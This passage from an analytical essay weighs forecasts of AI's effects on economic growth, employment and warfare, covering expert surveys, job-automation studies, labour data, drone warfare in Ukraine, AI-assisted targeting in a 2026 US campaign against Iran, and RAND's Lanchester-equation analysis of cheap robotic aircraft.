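Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of this kind and fitted it to American history. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. In their model, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. Growth becomes explosive if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, but not until around 2060.

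Despite their different numbers, the two camps agree that AI could cause explosive growth. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, weak links don't prevent it if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's, it happens when AI takes over the last tasks. The camps disagree about how long those last tasks will take to automate, and historical data can't settle the question because no economy has ever automated its research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

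AI could cause harm quickly even if economic growth is slow. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can damage everything that depends on it.

### What economists and other groups forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from five groups for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and just two of the economists were from the list of the most famous ones.

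Participants first divided 100% probability among three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
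- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It outdoes every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and cuts years of research to months or days.

They then forecast the US economy overall and in each scenario. These are the economists' median answers, except for the probabilities, which are averages. Participation, which was about 62% at the time, is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

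| Scenario | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 59.2% | 73.1% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 75.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

Weighting the growth forecast for each scenario by that scenario's probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%, which matches the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%. Medians don't have to average out this way, but a large gap would have suggested that the economists hadn't thought their answers through.

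The 2.5% forecast is almost the same as growth over the previous five years, but it is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were about 2%. The other groups forecast 2.4 or 2.5% for the years to 2030. The groups disagreed more about the late 2040s under rapid progress, when the economists expected 3.5% growth, superforecasters 4%, the public 4.5%, and people from AI companies and policy institutes 5.3%. No group's median was close to 30%.

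The rapid scenario is severe for jobs. Labour force participation falls 7 points, from 62% to 55%, a level last seen before women joined the workforce in large numbers. Participation also falls by 2.8 points in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing, so Karger and colleagues attribute only the other 4.2 points to AI. In a population of 270 million aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which they round down to about 10 million lost jobs.

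The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the same scenario. This is compatible with the participation forecast because a person who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. A forecast of how many people AI will put out of work therefore needs to cover participation as well as unemployment.

The economists expected most households to gain, but the richest to gain more. Under rapid progress, the middle household's income would rise by about a quarter after inflation, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, while the economy would more than double on their growth forecasts. Workers' share of output would drop from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. Economists and the public disagreed more about policy than about the forecasts. Only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.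 Most economists (72%) supported retraining.

### Disagreement about effects

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed about growth to 2030 mainly because they expected different effects from the same AI progress, not because they disagreed about how capable AI would become. About 84% of the variation in their forecasts was each person's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from people expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from people giving the scenarios different probabilities. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 40% of the variation and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%.

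As the table above shows, the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 differ by only 1.3 percentage points between the slowest and fastest scenarios, so changing the scenarios' probabilities can't change the overall forecast much. The economists expected firms to take decades to absorb even very capable AI, and they expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains.

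The test has a weakness at the top end because "rapid" covers everything from AI that just beats most professionals to machines that improve themselves every month. Two people may give it the same probability but picture very different machines, and the method then counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect was small, because participants' written explanations described similar things. They also suspect that participants stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those prominently.

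### The scenarios and AI in December 2026

With four years left, AI has already passed some of the slow scenario's limits. In that scenario, AI can do half of the jobs that take a person a day, but the best models now succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person a working week. The scenario also described AI as rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

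AI has not clearly reached the moderate scenario, which requires it to do almost all five-day programming jobs as reliably as a professional. A model that succeeds half the time falls well short of that, and in Epoch AI's autumn tests on its own staff's work, no model met the standard for an employee. The physical requirements look even further off, since robotaxis operate only in selected areas and no household robot can yet do the dishes in any American home as fast as a person.

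A forecaster who took this into account might cut the slow scenario to 10% and give moderate progress 55% and rapid progress 35%. With the economists' growth figures, her overall forecast would be 0.10 × 2.0 + 0.55 × 2.6 + 0.35 × 3.3 = 2.8%. More than doubling the chance of rapid progress adds only 0.3 percentage points. Similarly, in February 2026 economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice as high as in this survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5%. News about AI's abilities will do little to change such forecasts unless forecasters also change their views on how fast firms can use those abilities.

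### Electric motors and normal technology

The standard example of slow diffusion is the electric motor. Early twentieth-century factories ran their machines from one long rotating shaft, so the machines had to stand along it. As Aghion and Bunel explain, owners who switched to electricity kept this layout at first and gained little. Productivity rose only about thirty years after the invention, when motors had become small enough for each machine to have its own, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work.

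An AI forecast based on this lag depends heavily on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when researchers turned to machine learning, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the early 2050s.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish three stages, which are progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and argue that people and institutions limit the speed of the later stages. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's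 tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect regulators and users to insist on evidence that takes years to collect.

AI is spreading far faster than electricity did, since nobody had to rebuild a factory to start using ChatGPT, but having many users doesn't mean that work has changed much. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted 1.3 to 5.4% of American working hours in late 2024, and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected about 10% by 2030.

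A better reply is that firms may need to reorganise less as AI improves. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a firm has to redesign its work around a chatbot but could take on a fully capable AI agent much as it takes on a remote employee. New firms could also use AI from the start and undercut the old ones. And AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has already sped up progress in that research.

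For most of the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor still have the better evidence, because nobody has yet shown a large gain in national productivity from AI. Their argument is weakest for software and AI research, where the users are experts, mistakes usually do little harm, and a computer can check much of the work. A forecaster could reasonably expect a lag of months in those fields and a decade or more in hospitals.

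### Three forecasts about jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which found that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could in principle do each of 70 occupations. They trained an algorithm on those judgements, used it to rate 702 occupations, and counted the workers in occupations rated above 70%. Many people took the result to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, but the study assessed only whether computers could in principle do the work.

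Frey and Osborne's 47% is therefore a forecast of the share of American jobs that could be automated. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, regulation and new kinds of work. They gave only a rough date, perhaps a decade or two. American employment has grown by more than 20 million since 2013, which refutes the popular claim that 47% of jobs would disappear but does not refute their forecast.

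A stronger objection to how they counted is that a job such as bookkeeping includes some tasks that computers can do and others, such as calming an angry client, that computers can't. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists working for the OECD, repeated the exercise using what individual workers said they did in their jobs, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

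In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

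His mistake was to predict the future of a job from just one of its tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals may order more scans when each one takes less time to read. A student who followed his advice would have missed a well-paid profession with too few people in it, even if AI does eventually read every scan.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong. It may never be possible to score his forecast properly, because he said "could" and gave no probability. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5%, or 6% under rapid progress. Even a rise from the current rate to 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people in a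 workforce of roughly 170 million.

### The labour market in late 2026

Mass unemployment has not begun. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although the country lost 6,000 jobs that month, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That rate was slightly lower than when Amodei gave his warning.

Companies have also attributed relatively few layoffs to AI. According to *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide ordinarily lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month. The count depends on what companies say publicly. Managers may blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales, or avoid mentioning it to protect morale. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres had 319,000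 more jobs than its trend would predict, more than the number of layoffs it counted.

Layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hired, who may be the larger group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The study names AI as a possible cause. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the slowdown would probably have happened without AI. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

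Researchers have tried to separate AI from these other causes by comparing workers. Karger and colleagues describe an American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at firms that had adopted AI than at others. If AI were the main cause, the adopters should have cut back most. Another study found that wages in exposed American industries had not fallen, as they normally would if demand for workers had collapsed. There is good evidence that young office workers are having a hard time, but still only weak evidence that AI is the cause.

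It will take a long time to tell from national statistics which forecast is closer. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68. Suppose that growth also varies from year to year for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of an average over n years is then 1.2/√n, so it would take about 15 years of data for the 0.61-point gap between the forecasts to be twice the standard error. The decade that both papers forecast would be over by then. Data-centre construction also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because it raises output and employment now, whether or not the AI inside ever makes other firms more productive.

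The unemployment rate will be just as slow to show which forecast is right. Even if everyone who would have held the 1.5 million missing office jobs were now looking for work, they would account for less than one percentage point of the rate. Many have probably taken other jobs, stayed in education or stopped looking, so they aren't counted as unemployed. A rate of 4.0% in late 2026 is also consistent with both forecasts, because the economists expected little change and Amodei's warning allowed until 2030. A difference in graduate hiring between firms that use AI heavily and similar firms that don't should appear years before a change in the national unemployment rate.

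## Forecasting the effects on war

People who forecast wars have far fewer past cases to draw on than economists, who can compare a forecast of AI's effect on growth with decades of yearly statistics. Each war also has its own enemies, terrain and aims. Kott and Perconti's score of 76% is evidence that experts can often tell whether engineers will get a weapon to work. But even a correct forecast of a weapon leaves open who will win a war fought with it, how many people will die and what the war will settle.

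### Why war is harder to forecast than weapons

Opponents often adapt in ways a forecaster doesn't expect. Most drones in Ukraine in 2024 depended on a radio link to a human pilot, and both armies were jamming those links (Scharre, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that AI would take over the steering, and this has partly happened. Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last few hundred metres after losing contact with their pilot. But both sides also began controlling drones through a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't block, so these drones don't need AI.

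Realistic tests are rare. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla recounts how an AI called Falco beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights in August 2020. But the simulator gave Falco its opponent's exact position, which a real enemy would try to hide.

Much of the evidence that forecasters could learn from in a real war is secret. The United States and Israel bombed Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. News organisations reported that, according to US intelligence, Iran had kept most of its prewar missile capacity. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, contradicted those reports in Congress, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Anyone who had forecast that the bombing would destroy most of Iran's missiles can't check whether they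 were right, because the evidence is classified.

People can disagree about whether a campaign succeeded even when they have the evidence, because what force achieves depends on politics. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026), Cooper said that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Iran's government was intact, its nuclear material was still in place and the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Gulf oil, was closed. They could both be right. Small Wars Journal points out that Iran could keep ships away with just a credible threat to them, which requires little of the military power that bombing is good at destroying. A forecast that "the United States will achieve its objectives" would need resolution criteria that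 specify whose objectives count.

### Three forecasts that failed

In 1937 British defence planners estimated that 60 days of German bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. They thought Germany could drop 644 tons of bombs a day and that each ton would cause 50 casualties, a figure they took from raids on London in the First World War. Over 60 days, that gives about 1.9 million casualties, close to their total. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

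The planners had assumed that Germany would open the war with an all-out attack on London, but the main bombing began a year later. They had also extrapolated from a few raids on unprepared people to a country that would have shelters, a blackout and an evacuation scheme. The forecast helped bring about some of those precautions, which made it less accurate. But that can't explain most of the tenfold error, because many evacuees had gone home before the bombing started. The error also did harm, because fear of bombing influenced the British ministers who gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938.

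American planners made a different mistake in the 1990s. They believed in a revolution in military affairs, the idea that new technology and new organisation together can quickly change how wars are won. Their model was the 1991 Gulf War, in which satellites, stealth aircraft and guided bombs contributed to a quick defeat of Iraq's army. Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior American officer, argued that networked sensors could soon show a commander nearly everything important in an area 200 miles square.

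In 2003, American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Then insurgents hid among civilians and planted roadside bombs, and American troops stayed until 2011. The plan to link every sensor and weapon in one network "failed to live up to its promise", according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication. The planners had been largely right about battles between regular armies, but they overestimated how much winning those battles would settle.

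The third failure came in early February 2022, when General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russia's leaders assumed they could subjugate Ukraine in ten days, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war*. Ukraine held its capital, and Russian troops had left the surrounding region by early April. Milley gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast, but the governments that closed their embassies in Kyiv had plainly taken it seriously. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency later admitted to the Senate that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight.

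### Freedman's explanation, and some forecasts that held up

The British historian Lawrence Freedman studied 150 years of such predictions in *The Future of War: A History*. According to Schake in *Book Review Roundtable*, Freedman found that strategists keep expecting one decisive blow to settle a war. If the enemy survives it, the war drags on, and non-military factors such as money, allies and public patience matter more and more. All three failed forecasts fit this account. British planners expected a knockout from the air, American planners expected victory over Iraq's army to end the war, and Russian leaders expected to win by seizing the capital.

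Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked on technology for the Pentagon, object in the same roundtable that Freedman looks mostly at Britain and the United States and underrates superior technology. They cite the Gulf War, and blame the stalemates in Korea and Vietnam on leaders who would not use every weapon they had. That reply supports Freedman's argument more than it weakens it, because if political leaders decide which weapons an army may use, a forecaster can't predict the result from the weapons alone.

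Some forecasts of war have held up well. In 1898 the Polish banker Jan Bloch predicted how smokeless gunpowder and better rifles would change combat, with foresight that *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Brose, 2019) calls stunning. He expected soldiers to dig in, attackers to suffer terrible losses, and wars to become long stalemates that exhausted whole economies, much as happened from 1914. But he also concluded that war had become so horrific that it would be impossible, because he wrongly assumed that governments would reason about the new weapons as he did.

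In 2022, American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, when many European officials doubted it, but they misjudged how the fighting would go. Ukraine's determination was harder to observe than the troops gathering at the border, which satellites could photograph.

Schake's example of a lone forecaster who was right is Charles Dunlap, a military lawyer who described in 1996 how the United States would lose future wars. Dunlap deserves credit, but people remember him because he was right, and nobody has counted the other gloomy forecasts from that year.

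### RAND's four competitions

Forecasters can split a war into smaller contests and ask how AI would change each, rather than predict the whole war at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines four such contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The report is meant to make the debate more systematic. An earlier RAND study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken et al., 2024), lists deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its most important findings.

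The report's treatment of quantity and quality is based on an equation that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. As the U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains it, an army twice as large was twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery. Afterwards it was four times as powerful, because a larger army has more people shooting and gives the enemy more targets.

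Suppose one air force has A aircraft, each destroying enemy aircraft at a rate of a per minute, and its opponent has B aircraft with a rate of b. The first side loses b × B aircraft a minute and the second loses a × A. Both aA² and bB² then shrink at a rate of 2abAB, so the difference between them stays constant during the battle. The side that starts with the larger figure still has aircraft when the other has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its aircraft, a or b, multiplied by the square of their number.

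ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example. One side has 300 excellent aircraft, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950 simpler ones:

- The 300 have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The 950 have a strength of 1 × 950² = 902,500.
- The larger force wins, with √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304 aircraft left.

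The winners lose about 646 aircraft to destroy 300, which would be a terrible exchange if each lost aircraft carried a pilot. AI matters here because it removes the need for a pilot, and so for training, an ejection seat and life support. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 robots cost about as much as 202 crewed jets, so the winning side would have spent a third less than the side with 300. Under this law, the simpler aircraft is the better buy if the price ratio is higher than the square root of the lethality ratio. Here 4.7 is well above three, the square root of nine, though nobody has shown that a J-20 is exactly nine times as lethal as such a robot.

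The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND paper suggests this is about the largest advantage one side can get over a sophisticated enemy. The result depends heavily on the figure. If the 300 were ten times as lethal, only 50 of the 950 would survive. If they were 11 times as lethal, the 300 would win with about 89 left.

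### What the equation leaves out

The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy and that survivors switch instantly to new targets. If aircraft instead fought a series of one-on-one duels, strength would be quality multiplied by the number of aircraft. The table also includes a case halfway between, in which strength rises with the number of aircraft to the power of 1.5.

| How much numbers count | Strength of the 300 | Strength of the 950 | Winner |
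|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 810,000 | 902,500 | The 950 |
| To the power 1.5 | 46,765 | 29,281 | The 300 |
| Not squared | 2,700 | 950 | The 300 |

In this example the cheaper force wins only if the power is above about 1.9, and past air wars do not support so high a figure. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat did not obey the square law but showed an asymmetry between attackers and defenders. The 950 may still be the better purchase, but RAND's calculation alone doesn't show that it is.

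The equation also leaves out bases, fuel and retreat. American pilots beat the Me 262 partly by waiting near its airfields and attacking it as it landed. Germany was also short of fuel and trained pilots. Commanders usually withdraw long before losing every aircraft.

Missiles and attack drones need different mathematics, because they arrive in bursts and defenders shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed the salvo equations for such attacks. If a base can stop 90 drones at once and the enemy sends 100, 10 get through. If the enemy sends 110, 20 get through, so 10% more drones do twice the damage. The damage also doubles if the enemy sends 100 but the defender is short of interceptors and can stop only 80.

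The other three competitions affect how many aircraft each side has when the fight starts. The side with 950 needs at least 900 to match the strength of the side with 300. If decoys, jamming or hackers kept 6% of the 950 out of the battle, the remaining 893 would have a strength of about 797,000, and they would lose. Identical robots are especially vulnerable, since one software flaw could ground all of them.

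### Hiding, command and cyber

RAND researchers think AI could help armies hide as much as it helps them find the enemy, though many people expect it to make the battlefield transparent by combining satellite pictures, radar and intercepted messages. The researchers describe "fog of war machines" that would plan deception automatically, an idea that appeared earlier in War on the Rocks. Such a system might time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, send fake radio traffic and position swarms of decoys.

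Decoys work because, when they far outnumber real weapons, even a low error rate produces many false targets. If an army had 50 real missile launchers and 950 decoys, an AI that recognised 90% of the real ones and mistook 10% of the decoys for real would pick out 45 launchers and 95 decoys. About two-thirds of the bombs would then hit decoys. RAND also argues, on theoretical grounds, that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a quick approximate answer may be good enough to aim a missile.

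RAND researchers expect armies to keep mission command as they adopt AI, with senior officers setting the objective and local units choosing how to reach it. They don't expect AI to produce either a single brilliant machine general or swarms that decide everything for themselves, because headquarters and front-line units know different things, and faster thinking doesn't give either of them the other's information.

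In cyber warfare, attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND researchers think AI could help defenders more in the long run by writing software with fewer flaws, although the defenders' AI systems would also become targets. This benefit will be slow to reach armies that keep old software in service for decades. Attackers may get better tools soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the most advanced cyber capabilities of that month would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. That forecast can be checked by October 2027.

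Splitting war into four competitions shows what a forecast depends on, but a forecaster still has to add the dates and probabilities. The split also covers only the battlefield. Even if a planner in 2003 had known who would win each of the four competitions, that would not have been enough to predict what would happen in Iraq after Baghdad fell.

### What AI did in Ukraine and Iran

People often credit AI with the effects of cheap drones, most of which use little or no AI. The two recent wars make it possible to roughly separate the effects of AI from those of the drones.

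| War and side | What AI did | What drones did largely without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Guided some drones over the last few hundred metres; let others navigate without GPS | Caused most Russian casualties |
| United States in Iran | Sorted intelligence, ranked targets and helped plan strikes | Joined crewed aircraft and missiles in the attacks |
| Iran | Nothing that outside experts could detect | Hit American bases, Gulf oil and gas plants and a data centre |

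In Ukraine, humans still pilot most drones. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, knew of no true AI swarm when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, about three months after the Iran war began. The closest case was one Ukrainian operator controlling five or perhaps ten drones. Today's casualties are therefore not evidence that drones choosing their own targets are close to causing most of the casualties in a war, as someone might forecast they will by 2030.

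The United States used AI mainly at headquarters. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper did not name any product but confirmed that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and said humans would always decide what to shoot.

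The best source on the scale is *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief, which credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". According to World Ports' *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back '40 Years'*, Cooper's prepared testimony gave a combined total for American and Israeli forces of more than 13,500 strikes and 10,200 flights. These figures measure the size of the bombing, not how many targets AI found or how many the Americans would have hit without it.

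Stanley's speed figures also need care, partly because his office runs the system. He first writes that Maven and the data platform cut targeting from "days into seconds", and a page later that the time to coordinate targeting fell from "weeks to hours". He may have meant different steps, but seconds and hours are far apart. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the project behind Maven, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the platform combines about 170 sources of information. He thought it fair to ask how much of that was AI and how much was ordinary data matching.

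At this speed, people may not have checked the targets carefully. Arquilla calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each. This assumes that people reviewed the targets one at a time, but several teams could have worked at once, and humans had approved some targets before the war. Each review might have taken much longer, but outsiders don't know how long.

They don't know the error rate in Iran either, and there is no published figure for it. Feldstein cites reports that about 10% of the strikes Israel planned with similar systems in Gaza were mistakes. The same rate in Iran would mean about 1,300 wrong targets.

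The worst known mistake came on the first day, when a strike on an Iranian school killed about 150 people, 120 of them children, by Arquilla's account. He blames both AI that used old data and the humans who failed to check it. Shanahan, who stresses that he has no inside knowledge, doubts that AI was the root cause. He thinks the building was already on a list as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that people didn't notice it had become a school. The two agree that the information was out of date, a problem that a faster targeting system does not fix.

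### Cheap drones and America's lead

The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the present an age of "precise mass". Armies once had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but cheap electronics now let them have many accurate ones. The war in Ukraine is strong evidence for his view. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, and drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties. They have also made it hard for either army to gather troops for an attack.

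Iran is good evidence too. It fired more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region, according to defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Iran's Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or perhaps only $7,000, while a Patriot missile to intercept it costs $4 million. Even at the higher drone price, the defender spends over 100 times as much as the attacker. That ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit, and spending $4 million is worthwhile if it saves a $300 million radar plane. Supply is the more serious problem, because the United States used about half its Patriots in the war and will need years to replace them. Newer interceptors at about $15,000 each would make defence much cheaper, so it would be risky to assume that attackers will keep their cost advantage until 2035.

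Horowitz's argument could be right even with very little AI, so the wars in Ukraine and Iran are better evidence about cheap electronics than about AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests looking for four things in a revolution in military affairs: new technology, new weapons systems, new ways of fighting and new organisation. Its conclusion about AI was sceptical. Cheap drones in Ukraine come closer to meeting these criteria, since they have changed tactics on both sides and Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for them in 2024. In Iran, by contrast, the United States mostly used AI to find targets for bombers and missiles it already had.

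Scharre (2026) goes further than Horowitz and argues that the United States no longer has a discernible advantage in either drones or AI. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and anyone can buy or copy the technology. He therefore expects whoever adopts it best to win. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that the average technology gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was under three years.

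The evidence on drones supports him. The US Army was buying 50,000 a year when Ukraine was making four million. In 2023 a Pentagon programme set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but it produced only hundreds. The Army now wants at least a million drones by 2028, and a forecaster who starts from the earlier programme would give that a low chance. She should also consider the armoured vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon took years to act against roadside bombs, but it fielded 10,000 of the vehicles in about 18 months once the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007. A similar push for drones would raise the odds considerably. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that such a push would have to overcome.

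The evidence on AI supports Scharre less well. In Iran, American forces used language models at a scale that no other military had publicly matched, while Iran's drones apparently contained no AI. Scharre expects China's military to have equally capable models within months, and it probably will. But that forecast covers only capability, and he himself argues that access to a model matters less than years of learning to use it. The Pentagon started the project behind Maven in 2017, nine years before the Iran campaign, so the United States may still be ahead in experience.

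### Data, judgement and air power

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (*Texas National Security Review*) that AI's success in business may not carry over to war, because commercial AI relies on conditions that peaceful institutions create. A shop has millions of similar transactions to learn from, customers who seldom sabotage the data, and an agreed goal. In war, events are rare, the enemy falsifies the data, and governments argue about what they want. He therefore expects AI to be most useful for military work that resembles office work, and to make human judgement more important.

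The Iran campaign fits this well, because American analysts worked on secure networks, the enemy could do little to stop the aircraft, and many of the targets were buildings, which could not move. Few wars will have better conditions for AI. Using the campaign to forecast how AI would perform against China means assuming that China could not jam, deceive or hack the system any better than Iran did.

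Ukraine is a harder case for Lindsay's argument, because AI guides drones there through heavy jamming, in conditions far less orderly than an office. But steering towards a vehicle that a human has already chosen is a narrow task with a clear goal, and Ukraine has huge amounts of combat video to train the AI on. AI that searched a wide area and decided for itself what to attack would be a better test of his argument.

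John Arquilla, a veteran defence analyst, agrees that AI helps drones in close combat but thinks the US Air Force is using it for the wrong purpose. In his August 2026 article for the magazine *Noema*, he argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war on its own, and that AI didn't change this in Iran. Of the wars he reviews, in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq (twice), Serbia and Afghanistan, bombing came close to success only in Serbia, where 78 days of it in 1999 still did negligible damage to hidden Serbian troops. Enemies still hide from bombing. Defense One (2026) reports that Cooper asked Congress for better ways to hit buried targets because "everybody is going underground".

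Arquilla picked these wars to make his case, and he underrates bombing in some of them. He writes that it did little to help the ground advance in 1991, though most accounts credit it with a large part in breaking the Iraqi army. His main point still holds, because the Iraqis left Kuwait only after a ground attack. One partial success in six wars is a crude base rate, but it would have been a better guide to the outcome in Iran than the number of targets AI could process.

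In June, more than two months after the bombing stopped, Iran's government was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla calls this a failure of AI-aided air power, but AI may have done everything its users asked, which was to find and rank targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. Whether a government will surrender is a separate forecast, so a planner who expects AI to double the number of targets struck in the next war has little reason to raise their estimate of the chance of surrender by much.

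## Forecasting the effects on politics and civil society

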